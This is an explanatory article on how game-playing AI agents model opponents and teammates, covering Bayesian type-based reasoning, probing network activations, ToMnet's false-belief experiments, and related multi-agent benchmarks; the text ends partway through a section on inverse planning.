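# How game-playing AI agents model their opponents and teammates

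## What it means for an agent to model another agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Agent modelling is the study of agents that predict one another, such as a poker program that estimates which cards its opponent holds or a robot that guesses which way an oncoming person will step. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) traces the idea back to the beginnings of game theory and to "fictitious play", a procedure from 1951 in which each player uses how often the other has made each move as an estimate of the other's strategy.

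### Another player as part of the environment

Many game-playing agents are now trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that keeps an internal state, roughly a summary of what it has observed so far, and uses a rule called a policy to choose an action from that state. The environment then returns a new observation, which the agent uses to update its state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of those numbers. This framework has no labels for correct actions and no separate component for other agents.

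In chess, an agent can observe the whole state of the game. In a partially observable environment, it can observe only part of the state and has to rely on memory and inference. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists poker and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, among partially observable multi-agent games. Each player in such a game has its own observations and rewards.

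A toy case shows how a second agent changes the loop. Two agents meet in a corridor, over and over. Each steps to the left or the right side, as seen from a camera overhead, and both score a point if they pick different sides. Suppose the partner steps left 80% of the time. Stepping right then succeeds 80% of the time. If the partner's habit shifts to 30%, the same step succeeds 30% of the time, although no wall has moved. Write $T$ for the rules of the game, $\pi_j$ for the partner's policy and $h$ for the history so far. The chance that agent $i$'s action $a_i$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

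$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, h) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid h)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j).$$

An agent that learns from reward alone experiences only the blend on the left-hand side, which changes when $\pi_j$ changes. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as non-stationarity that can arise even if the environment itself stays the same.

An agent can relearn whenever the odds shift, or it can keep a separate estimate of another player's policy, $\pi_j$, revise it as that player moves, and compute a best response, the policy that earns most against the estimate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly defines opponent modelling as a function from the available data to an estimate of the other players' policies, and names two difficulties. The other policies may change while the data are still arriving,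 and the other players may also be modelling the agent. A full model of a partner would then include the partner's guess about the agent, the partner's guess about the agent's guess, and so on.

### What a model predicts and where it sits

An agent model is any structure that predicts another agent's actions, goals, beliefs or abilities. If the other agent is a rival it is an opponent model, and if a teammate, a partner model. (The literature often uses "opponent modelling" for both. Albrecht and Stone put this down to the early work on competitive games such as chess.)

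The simplest thing to predict is another agent's next action, which the modelling agent can use directly in planning. Knowing the other agent's goal also helps predict its behaviour in new situations. If the partner in the corridor wants the left-hand door, the agent can predict what it will do when a crate blocks its usual path, where the frequencies of its past actions don't help. Beliefs matter when the partner is mistaken. If the partner did not see somebody lock the left-hand door, it will still walk there, and an observer who knows about the lock can predict the wasted trip by attributing a false belief to it. Ability matters because real players fall short of ideal play. Classical chess programs planned against an opponent who never errs, but Albrecht and Stone describe how researchers came to see that knowing a player's actual limitations could produce better results. Finally, an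 agent can model another agent's type, a complete specification of behaviour that gives a probability for every action after every history. A type can be as simple as "steps left four times in five".

Any of these predictions can come from either a hand-built or a learned model. In a hand-built model, people specify the form, such as a list of types or a rational planner, though they may fit its parameters to data. A learned model gets both its form and its content from training a neural network. It is explicit if it is a separate component that predicts the other agent, like ToMnet, a network that learns to predict the agents it observes.

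In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) give a player an explicit learned model of its opponent. Two agents race for food on a foggy 11-by-11 grid. A transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, turns the player's recent observations into a heat map of where the opponent is heading. After each game, the square where the opponent next found food becomes the training label for the moves leading up to it. The player's main network receives the heat map as an extra input layer, alongside walls and food.

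An implicit model is information about the other agent in the activations of a network trained only on reward. Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. The network has no separate component for modeling the other agent, and nobody put the information there on purpose, so finding out whether it exists takes an experiment.

### A list of types, and a partner who is not on it

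One can follow every step of a hand-built model, including the step where it goes wrong. Albrecht and Stone describe a common approach called type-based reasoning, in which the designer lists possible types for the other agent and gives each a prior probability. After each observed move, the modelling agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each type's probability by the probability of the move under that type, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

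Take two types for the corridor. Type A steps left 80% of the time, type B 30%, and the priors are equal. After two left moves,

$$P(A \mid \text{left, left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.73} \approx 0.88.$$

The method is attractive because it is fast. Two moves have taken the agent from no opinion to a fairly firm one. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, also prove that if the partner keeps to one type, and that type is on the list with a prior above zero, the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate. The agent may still not know which type it faces, since two types can behave alike until a situation arises in which they would act differently.

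Now let the real partner step left 55% of the time. Neither type fits, and in percentage points both miss by the same 25. But Bayes' rule works with ratios of probabilities. Each left move adds $\ln(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.981$ to the log-odds of A over B, and each right move subtracts $\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 1.253$. The average change per move is therefore

$$0.55 \times 0.981 - 0.45 \times 1.253 \approx -0.024.$$

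The drift is tiny but does not stop, so the probability of B goes to one and the agent becomes certain that its partner steps left 30% of the time.

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of it matches the process that produced the data. The posterior then settles on the option with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. Here the divergence is 0.159 for A and 0.135 for B, so the posterior settles on B. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) analyses the same situation, in which a learner considers only A and B but the truth is C. More data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally does not remove the effect of a wrong model (Jewson 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). Adding options does not help if the truth is still missing. *Misspecification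 in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves the same kind of convergence for infinite-dimensional models whose prior leaves out the truth.

In the corridor example, the even prior gives a blended forecast of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$ before any move. This is exactly right, so learning can only make it worse. An agent that acts on this forecast steps right and gets past its partner 55% of the time. An agent that has settled on B steps left and expects to get past 70% of the time, but does so only 45% of the time.

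The agent also takes a long time to settle on B. Chance fluctuations outweigh the drift for roughly the first two thousand moves, so the agent tends to become certain of one type or the other well before it settles on B. After a hundred moves, it assigns more than 95% probability to B in a little under half of all games and to A in about three in ten.

An agent cannot detect any of this from its belief alone. Albrecht and colleagues point out that posteriors rank the listed types against one another and are "no measure of truth". They propose a statistical test that runs during play. The agent generates imaginary moves from the favoured type, scores them alongside the partner's real moves, and rejects the type if the real ones look too unlike what it would have produced. In the corridor, counting left moves would be enough, because B predicts about 30 in a hundred, give or take five, and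 the partner makes about 55. The more elaborate test is needed when a type's predictions vary from move to move, because a simple count then fails.

Albrecht and colleagues also examine an updating rule, meant for partners who switch between types, that adds the probabilities of past moves instead of multiplying them. In the corridor, this rule would settle at about 52% confidence in A and forecast 56% left moves, which is nearly right. But even when the list of types is complete and the agent faces a genuine A, the rule settles at only about 64% confidence in A, however long the agent watches.

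The harm from assuming a wrong type depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues imagine a partner that alternates left, right, left, right, and an agent that has to match it once. If the only type on the agent's list alternates in the opposite order, the agent picks the wrong side every time and always expects to succeed. With two other wrong types, it succeeds by the second move because both predict that move correctly. A similar type can also be enough in practice. Albrecht and Stone cite grid-world teammates that did well without the true type as long as the list included one close to it.

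### Finding a model in a network's activations

The usual tool for finding an implicit model is a probe. A researcher records a network's activations at many moments of many games and labels each record with a variable such as the partner's type. The researcher then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations and tests it on records held out from training. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) explains why the probe should be simple. If the function from activations to label is very complex, its success reveals little about the network.

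A high score means little on its own and should first be compared with chance. If seven in ten partners are type A, a classifier that always answers "A" is right 70% of the time.

A probe on the raw input is the control that I'd-be-surprised results most often need, and the corridor shows why.

The log-odds of A over B are a weighted sum of the partner's past moves, so a linear probe on the list of moves alone recovers the ideal Bayesian belief. Finding the same belief in an agent's activations would then show only that the agent had kept its input. Li and colleagues therefore count a representation as learned only if no comparably simple function of the input yields it. The comparison is unfair if the network has a memory and the raw-input probe gets only the current observation, because the probe on the activations may then do better through memory alone.

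Another baseline is an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Its activations still contain a mixture of past observations, which a probe can often decode. Only the trained network's improvement over that score can be attributed to training. The agent's output needs a similar check. If the agent always steps right with type A and left with type B, a probe near the end of the network may only be recovering the chosen action.

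*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) split its data 65 to 35, so that no decision was used both to find a pattern in the activations and to evaluate it. A probe for partner models has to be tested on partners left out of its training data entirely, because held-out episodes alone are too weak a test. If the same ten partners appear in both parts of the data, a probe can learn to recognise each one by some quirk and attach the right label to it, without finding anything that ten new partners would share.

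### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Li and colleagues point out that, logically, one part of a network's activations could hold the model while the later layers draw only on the other part. An agent in the corridor might store its partner's type as a side effect of remembering moves, and still step to the right every time, whatever that type is.

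Explicit models can go unused in the same way. When Petran and Edelkamp trained their opponent model and their player together from scratch, the model's early heat maps were close to noise. The player's network learned to give them almost no weight and rarely began to use them again. Petran and Edelkamp therefore had to train the opponent model beforehand, on games between scripted players.

A causal intervention directly tests whether a network uses the information it encodes. The experimenter changes an activation, holds the rest of the set-up fixed and looks for a change in behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when that neuron was fixed at zero and positive text when it was fixed at one.

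Petran and Edelkamp tested their trained player with its heat map replaced by zeros. On the map with dense food, the player kept its advantage over a version without an opponent model, so they attribute the advantage there to the model stabilizing training. On the sparse map, the player relied on the heat map during play, though less as the fog thinned. However, a proper heat map sums to one, so the player never saw an all-zero one in training, and any drop in performance may come partly from the unfamiliar input. Replacing the heat map with one from another game would be a cleaner test.

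Games are more complicated to study than single predictions because a changed action changes everything that follows. Lorè and colleagues studied language models playing repeated two-player games, rather than agents that had learned the games by reinforcement. In two of the models, they found a direction in the activations that separated messages about mutual benefit from self-serving ones. They removed the component along that direction each time a player chose an action, then let the game continue. The players switched between actions more often than in matched games without the removal. Replaying a fixed record would have shown the effect on each move separately, but not how the partner responded. They also compared adding their direction with adding a random one of equal size, since a large enough change in any direction may disturb a network.

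### Self-play, cross-play and novel partners

In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. This is convenient because the partners are unlimited and their skill rises with the agent's own. It also makes the partner unusually easy to model, because it has the same habits as the agent.

Suppose that two agents in a corridor learn through self-play to use a short step back to mean "you go first". This is a convention, a shared but arbitrary rule that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal effect. In another training run with a different random start, the same step comes to mean "follow me". Both pairs may score perfectly among themselves but collide when the experimenter mixes them. Testing agents with partners they didn't train with is called cross-play. A high self-play score with a low cross-play score suggests that the agents have learned each other's conventions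 but little about how to work out a stranger's.

A novel partner is a teammate or opponent absent from training, and some are more novel than others. The partner may be a second run of the same training procedure, a program of another design, or a person. It may share the goals of the partners in training or have different ones. Petran and Edelkamp's player kept its advantage against a new opponent that was also after food, but lost it against one that could see the whole map and hunted the player. They had expected this, because predicting the hunter's destination gives the player little information beyond its own position. They describe the new food-seeker as unseen "by the learner", but their predictor had already trained on games between scripted players. An opponent can therefore be new to the part of an agent that chooses actions and familiar to the part that models opponents.

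## Machine Theory of Mind: a network that learns to predict other agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to learn how agents differ by observing a population of them, so a designer doesn't have to list the types of partner in advance. The network, ToMnet, is named after theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Earlier computer models of this ability were mostly hand-built. They assumed that people plan more or less rationally, and inferred the goals and beliefs that would make a person's actions sensible. ToMnet contains no planner or list of goals, and learns about agents through practice at predicting them.

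### The three parts of ToMnet

The agents move around 11-by-11 grid mazes with random walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves one square or stays where it is, and it consumes an object by stepping on it. Each agent has its own reward function and field of view, so two agents in the same maze may pursue different objects and see different parts of the maze. ToMnet receives the whole maze and every move the agent makes, but not the agent's reward function, its policy or any label that identifies it.

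The character net processes the agent's past episodes. It turns each episode $\tau_{ij}$ (the $j$-th episode of agent $i$) into a short vector and adds the vectors up:

$$e_{\text{char},i} = \sum_{j} f_\theta(\tau_{ij}).$$

The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that the network uses to represent the agent. The list has two or eight numbers, depending on the experiment. Because the embedding is a sum, the order of the episodes doesn't matter and the number of episodes can vary.

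The mental state net processes the current episode, up to the step before the prediction, along with the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi(\tau_{0:t-1},\, e_{\text{char}}).$$

Its output is much larger, 32 numbers for each square of the grid, which leaves room for something like a map.

The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each of the five actions, the probability that the agent will consume each object before the episode ends, and a map of where the agent will spend its time. This map is a successor representation, in which squares the agent reaches soon count for more than squares it reaches late. For an actual path, the value of square $s$ at time $t$ is

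$$SR_\gamma(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^{k}\, \mathbf{1}[s_{t+k} = s],$$

where $T$ is the end of the episode and $Z$ makes the map sum to one. ToMnet predicts three of these maps. The one with $\gamma = 0.5$ covers roughly the next two steps, and the one with $\gamma = 0.99$ effectively covers the rest of the episode.

Each prediction has a loss, and the sum of these losses is used to train all three parts together. For the next action, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that ToMnet gave to the action the agent took. Training does not explicitly require the character net to store goals or the mental state net to store memories. The names describe the information each part has access to, and experiments are needed to find out whether they also describe what each part contains.

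### A prior in the weights, a posterior in the embedding

This kind of training is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In each example, ToMnet is given a few past episodes from one agent and makes predictions about that agent. Because the same weights are used for every agent, they capture what the agents have in common, while the embeddings capture what is specific to each one. In Bayesian terms, the weights encode a prior over agents and the embedding encodes a posterior. After training, ToMnet can adapt to a new agent in a single pass through the network, because only the embeddings change and the weights stay fixed.

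Rabinowitz and colleagues first tried this on agents for which the right answer is a short formula. Each agent ignores the maze and picks among the five actions with fixed probabilities of its own. A "species" is a way of drawing those probabilities, namely a Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter $\alpha$ for every action. With $\alpha = 0.01$, nearly every agent has one favourite action that it repeats. With $\alpha = 3$, agents mix all five. If an agent has taken action $a$ on $n_a$ of $N$ occasions, Bayes' rule gives

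$$P(a \mid \text{data}) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}.$$

Before any observation, the probability of a step to the left is 20% for both species. After one step left, the probability of another is 96% in the first species and 25% in the second. After five in a row, it is 99% and 40%. A ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents of one species learned to approximate the formula for that species. Its two-number embeddings also separated agents by the action they had taken most often. This makes sense because the formula needs only the action counts, and a sum over episodes is a natural place to keep them.

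ToMnet's predictions got worse when it was tested on a different species from the one it trained on, because it had learned the prior of its training species. An exact Bayesian with the wrong prior would make the same kind of error. With the prior for $\alpha = 0.01$, it would see an $\alpha = 3$ agent step left once and put 96% on a repeat, although such agents repeat themselves only about a quarter of the time. This resembles the corridor agent with two wrong types, except that a Dirichlet prior rules nothing out, so enough observations would outweigh it. It's less clear that ToMnet would recover in the same way, because it never trained with more than ten observations of an agent.

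Another ToMnet trained on a mixture of the two species and learned to infer the species as well as the individual. An exact Bayesian observer that starts with even odds learns nothing about the species from one left step, because that step has a 20% probability under both. If the second step is also left, the probability of the repetitive species rises to 79%, and if it is right, the probability falls to 5%. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that none of this is surprising, given what was already known about networks and inference. They argue that reasoning about other agents starts with an ordinary inference problem like this one.

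### Inferring goals

The next agents have goals, set by the reward each one gets for each object. These rewards are drawn from a distribution so lopsided that usually only one object matters to a given agent. An agent loses 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents see the whole maze and compute the best route with value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Consuming any object ends the episode.

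After seeing one complete past episode, ToMnet could predict an agent's next action, final object and approximate route in a new maze. In a harder version of the task, it saw only snapshots, each a single position and move, from at most ten past episodes. One snapshot is weak evidence, since a step left may lead towards several objects, and the predictions improved as snapshots accumulated. Even with no snapshots, ToMnet did better than chance. It predicted that an agent would move out of corners, and that an agent shut in with a single object would consume it regardless of its preferences, because ending the episode stops the penalties.

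With a two-number embedding, the agents fell into groups by preferred object, even when ToMnet had to predict only the next action. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for recovering goals from behaviour, explicitly solves for a reward function. ToMnet was not trained to do this, but in this simple world an agent's preferred object is most of what there is to learn about it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then made a fifth of the agents greedy by raising their penalty per move to 0.5. Two moves cancel the largest reward any object could give such an agent, so it generally takes the closest one. A short walk to the green object is now ambiguous, because the agent may like green or may only be avoiding a longer walk. A long walk to the orange object is much clearer evidence of a preference. ToMnet predicted orange from every starting square after seeing a long walk to orange, but mostly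 predicted the nearest object after seeing a short walk to green.

### Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

The designers knew exactly how the earlier agents worked, so a hand-built model could have predicted them. The next agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They earn the most reward by reaching a fifth object, the subgoal, and then their preferred object. They come in three species. Blind agents have a memory but receive only their own last action and reward. "Sighted, stateless" agents see a 5-by-5 window around themselves but have no memory. "Sighted, stateful" agents have both the window and a memory.

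ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents, from three species, four preferred objects and ten random seeds, and tested on another 120 from ten other seeds. These counts somewhat overstate the variety of agents. According to the appendices, the four preferences come from swapping object colours in a trained agent's input, so each set contains only 30 separately trained networks, each in four colourings. Rabinowitz and colleagues also kept only the best 20 of every 33 networks, so neither set included badly trained agents.

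The table gives ToMnet's losses on the held-out agents (lower is better).

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Object consumed | Future locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither character nor mental state net | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, with character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
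| Both, with mental state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

A loss of 0.73 means that ToMnet typically assigned a probability of 48% to the action the agent took, compared with 33% for the version with neither net and 20% for a random guess. ToMnet's loss on new episodes from the training agents was 0.72, so it predicted networks it had not been trained on almost as well.

The shuffled rows show the results of a causal intervention, in which the prediction net receives an embedding from another example in the same batch. With the wrong character embedding, the loss on the next action rises to 1.69, worse than the 1.61 for a uniform guess, so the prediction net relies on the embedding. The prediction of which object is consumed depends heavily on the character embedding and only slightly on the mental state, as it should for a lasting preference.

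The embedding was harder to interpret. This ToMnet trained poorly with a two-dimensional embedding, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could find no structure in plots of an eight-dimensional one. They then added an information bottleneck. Each agent's embedding became a Gaussian distribution $q$ instead of a fixed vector, and the loss gained a penalty $\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ for departing from a standard Gaussian prior $p$, with $\beta$ rising from 0 to 0.01 during training. This penalized the embedding for carrying information about an agent. Four of the eight dimensions went unused, two came to encode the species, and the other two encoded the preferred object. For blind agents, whose behaviour doesn't reveal which colour they like, the two preference dimensions stayed at the prior.

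The plots also showed that the sighted, stateless agents unexpectedly formed two clusters. Rabinowitz and colleagues set the character embedding to the centre of each cluster and compared the moves that ToMnet predicted. Agents in one cluster went round the maze clockwise, and those in the other went anticlockwise. Without a memory, the agents had learned to explore by following a wall, some keeping it on their right and others on their left. A designer listing agent types by hand would probably have grouped them as a single type.

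### The Sally–Anne test on a grid

In the Sally–Anne test, a child watches Sally put a toy in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the toy to a box, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the truth. The experimenter also asks where the toy is now and where it was at first, to check that the child has followed the story, as Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*.

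To test ToMnet on false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues needed agents that could be wrong about where objects were. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly trade places. An agent that had the objects in view could react. If the whole swap happened outside its view, its memory and next move did not change, and it set off for the old location. Because the agents had trained with these swaps, they also learned to correct themselves once they could see that something was wrong.

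The test forces an agent along a fixed path. The agent sees its preferred blue object, walks away from it to the subgoal, and would normally turn back left. The experimenters varied the path's length to put the swap inside or outside the agent's 5-by-5 window. The agents' probability of turning back fell sharply when the swap was at most two squares away and didn't change when it was farther off. Although ToMnet saw every swap, it predicted that an agent that had missed one would go back to where the blue object used to be.

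A hand-made scene could be a lucky case, so Rabinowitz and colleagues repeated the comparison in randomly sampled mazes, selecting episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way. They ran each situation with and without a swap and measured how much the agent's next-move probabilities changed. Only swaps inside the agents' window affected these probabilities. ToMnet predicted a less sharp cutoff, expecting distant swaps to have some influence on agents that couldn't have seen them. It also predicted the agents' later corrections.

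Surprisingly, a ToMnet trained on the same agents in mazes without swaps produced curves of the same shape. It predicted that agents would act on outdated information, although no agent had done so in its training data.

A plausible explanation is that ToMnet learns most of what it needs from ordinary episodes. In these, an agent often walks away from an object it prefers because the object has never come into its window. To predict such moves, ToMnet has to learn that they depend on what the agent has seen along its path, and that the full maze can be misleading. At test time, the frames from before the swap still show the object's old location.

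This leaves open how much of a belief ToMnet represents. A simpler rule that uses the current frame for nearby objects and older frames for distant ones would produce similar curves, because in the single-window experiment an object's distance determines whether the agent can see it. Rabinowitz and colleagues partly separated distance from visibility by training ToMnet on agents with different windows, from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. ToMnet inferred from past episodes how far an agent could see, and predicted different reactions to a swap at the same distance. The simpler rule would therefore need at least a separate radius for each agent. A sharper test would let an agent watch the swap and then walk out of range. A model that tracks what the agent saw should predict that it will head for the new location, while one that only discounts distance would predict the old one.

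### Predicting beliefs directly

Predicted moves reveal a belief only if the agent is about to act on it, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to output beliefs. They gave the maze agents an extra output that reported where each object was, as a probability for each of the 121 squares plus one for "absent". They then used these reports as training labels for a new output of ToMnet, which still had only the agents' behaviour as input. ToMnet learned that agents with small windows are more likely to report false locations, again with a soft boundary.

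An agent's report of its beliefs is read from the same memory that drives its moves, but the moves don't depend on the report. ToMnet was therefore learning to predict what an agent would report if asked. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale as it stands, because training requires access to other agents' beliefs and nobody can list every belief that might matter.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, accept the need for labels and use them to build a model with editable belief estimates. Simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, in six categories such as food or classes. Every place is open, so any belief that one is closed is false. The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks. Its goal predictor receives only those two estimates and an encoding of the current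 walk. An experimenter can change one belief estimate and see how this affects the predicted destination.

Doering and colleagues compare the network with a hand-built Bayesian planner, which assumes that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route, as they do in the simulator. With half the walk visible, the network predicted the right destination 36.3% of the time for pedestrians seen in training, and the planner 34.8%. For pedestrians absent from training, the planner did better, with 40.4% against the network's 36.1%. With the whole walk visible, the planner reached 93.1% on pedestrians seen in training and the network 55.6%. The planner's correct assumption about how people walk helped it considerably here, but such an assumption is easiest to get right in a simulator.

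The network's belief estimates were weak. Its F1 score for identifying places a pedestrian wrongly thought closed was 33%, a measure that combines the share of such places it found with the share of its guesses that were right. The network hardly needed the belief component to predict where people went, since a version without it came within one percentage point of the full model. Editing the beliefs did affect the predictions. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability, and open places in the same category gained on average, though not consistently from one episode to the next.

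### What the experiments leave out

In all but one experiment, ToMnet's held-out agents shared their design, task and training algorithm with the agents it trained on, and differed in their random seeds. The exception, an experiment with random agents, tested ToMnet on a species of agent missing from its training, and its predictions were worse. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not, for example, train it on blind and stateless agents and then test it on one with both sight and memory.

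ToMnet also receives the whole maze as input. Attributing a false belief requires some idea of the truth, which ToMnet therefore doesn't have to infer. A player with a limited view has to estimate both where the objects are and what the other agent has seen of them, and an error in the first estimate carries over into the second. Rabinowitz and colleagues list limited visibility as a challenge for later work, along with putting ToMnet inside an agent that has to act.

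"Machine Theory of Mind" uses mazes that contain one agent at a time. The agent has nobody to respond to, so ToMnet never has to model what the agent thinks of anyone else. ToMnet is also only a spectator, and nothing depends on its predictions. Even if they are good, they don't show whether a player would use them. In Petran and Edelkamp's food-gathering game, a player could learn to ignore its opponent model.

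A different objection is to the amount of training data ToMnet needs. Mao and colleagues report a calculation by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger. ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and an infant learning at that rate would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The comparison is fair for the prior, which ToMnet has to build from nothing, but not for the posterior, because a trained ToMnet can learn a good deal about a new agent from one episode.

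Accurate prediction also does not show that a network is modelling minds. In *Theory of Machine Networks*, Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018) trained a simplified ToMnet on 42 cars in a driving simulator. It predicted how a car would move next from a record of its throttle, brakes, steering and movement. It did nearly as well on 12 other cars, with a mean squared error of 0.008 against 0.004. The paper gives no baseline, and a low error may be easy to achieve because, at ten readings a second, a car's next movement is much like its last. The embeddings placed the SUVs close together, probably because of their weight. A network can therefore predict unseen individuals and group them sensibly even when they have no beliefs or goals. The case for calling ToMnet a theory of mind depends much more on the false-belief test.

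### Observers that also play

In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) object to passive observers and introduce SymmToM, a game in which every agent has to watch, talk and move. Three or four agents share a grid, and each starts with some pieces of information. On every turn an agent can move one square and say one piece it knows, which only agents on neighbouring squares hear. The speaker earns a reward when a listener didn't already know the piece. Every agent can see the whole grid, so it may notice two others standing together without knowing what they said. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its own base, receive a large reward, forget, and start again.

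Sclar and colleagues gave some players an explicit partner model, a table $K$ in which $K_{ij}$ records whether agent $j$ knows piece $i$. Most updates to the table follow from the rules: when the player says something, everyone in range hears it, and when the player hears something, so does anyone else near the speaker. For conversations out of earshot, they tried three approaches. The "conservative" player assumes that nothing was said. The "greedy" player assumes that each speaker chose the piece that the fewest listeners knew. The "estimated" player uses a small network that outputs probabilities. The players themselves are learned, but their partner models are hand-built, except for the network in the estimated player.

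They trained all the players with MADDPG, a standard algorithm for several agents learning at once. The table shows the average reward per agent with three agents on a 6-by-6 grid. The oracle is a learned player that is given what every player actually knows, and the scripted player follows a fixed routine of meeting in the middle and taking turns to talk.

| Player | 3 pieces | 6 pieces | 9 pieces |
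|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 39 | 53 | 58 |
| Oracle | 42 | 48 | 41 |
| No memory | 40 | 18 | 15 |
| General learned memory | 39 | 19 | 18 |
| Conservative model | 36 | 26 | 33 |
| Greedy model | 37 | 26 | 34 |
| Estimated model | 41 | 20 | 15 |

The partner models do not increase the reward when there are only three pieces of information. When there are nine, players with either of the two hand-built models earn nearly twice the reward of a player that has a memory but no dedicated place to store what others know. The learned estimate of unheard conversations did not help, and Sclar and colleagues think its flexibility made training harder.

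They interpret the remaining gap to the oracle as a sign of how hard theory of mind still is for such players. That seems right for the middle column, but on the largest setting, with four agents, a 12-by-12 grid and twelve pieces, the oracle itself scored only 33, while the scripted routine scored 99. The players without the oracle's information scored 14 to 16. Most of the shortfall there came from inefficient movement and communication, which perfect knowledge of the other agents didn't fix.

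Sclar and colleagues also staged short scenes similar to the Sally–Anne test, in which they controlled all but one agent. The players generally failed the scenes that required them to remember what they had heard or infer an exchange they had not heard. In another scene, the player had to anticipate that a second agent would go looking for a third, and players succeeded about 75% of the time. But the player without memory succeeded 74% of the time and the oracle 76%, so success in this scene is poor evidence that a player models other agents.

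Other successors change what the observer predicts or reward it for predicting. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams, using one model to predict several types of agent from the viewpoints of different observers. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), players earn an extra reward during training for predicting one another's beliefs. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2025) tests such players with a cooperative card game in which they have to group face-down cards by colour. Each round, one player privately looks at two cards, moves one of them and may leave a hint, so the others have to infer colours they haven't seen from what that player does. Ending the game early earns a higher score but risks losing everything, so players can do badly if they are overconfident in their beliefs.

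*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) puts the predictor inside a player that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The player sees only part of the game and uses a separate memory module to track its partner's state. This module receives the player's observation with a direct cue to the partner's orientation masked, which pushes it to infer the orientation from the history. In forecasting the partner's actions, the module distinguishes lasting tendencies from momentary reactions, much as ToMnet's character and mental state nets were meant to.

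Labels are still needed when a network learns to model partners within a game. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The designers choose the possible intentions beforehand, such as picking up an onion, and the game supplies the correct labels during training. A partner with a plan outside that list would pose the same problem as the corridor partner whose type was missing. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language-model agent to model a partner within a shared task, and both start as copies of the same base model. The partner is therefore easy to obtain but, at least at first, unusually similar to the agent modelling it.

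## Learned observers and Bayesian planners on tests designed for infants

The hand-built observers before ToMnet mostly use inverse planning. They compute how an agent would move towards each possible goal if it took sensible routes, then compare those predictions with its actual moves. Two benchmarks modelled on experiments with infants give inverse planners and ToMnet-like networks the same tests.

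### From a path to a goal

Let $Q_g(s,a)$ be minus the total cost of reaching goal $g$ from state $s$ if the agent starts with action $a$. Agents don't always take the cheapest route, so the usual model makes cheap actions more probable without making them certain:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the agent's efficiency. At zero the agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the cheapest action. Bayes' rule then turns a path into a belief about the goal:

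$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, g).$$

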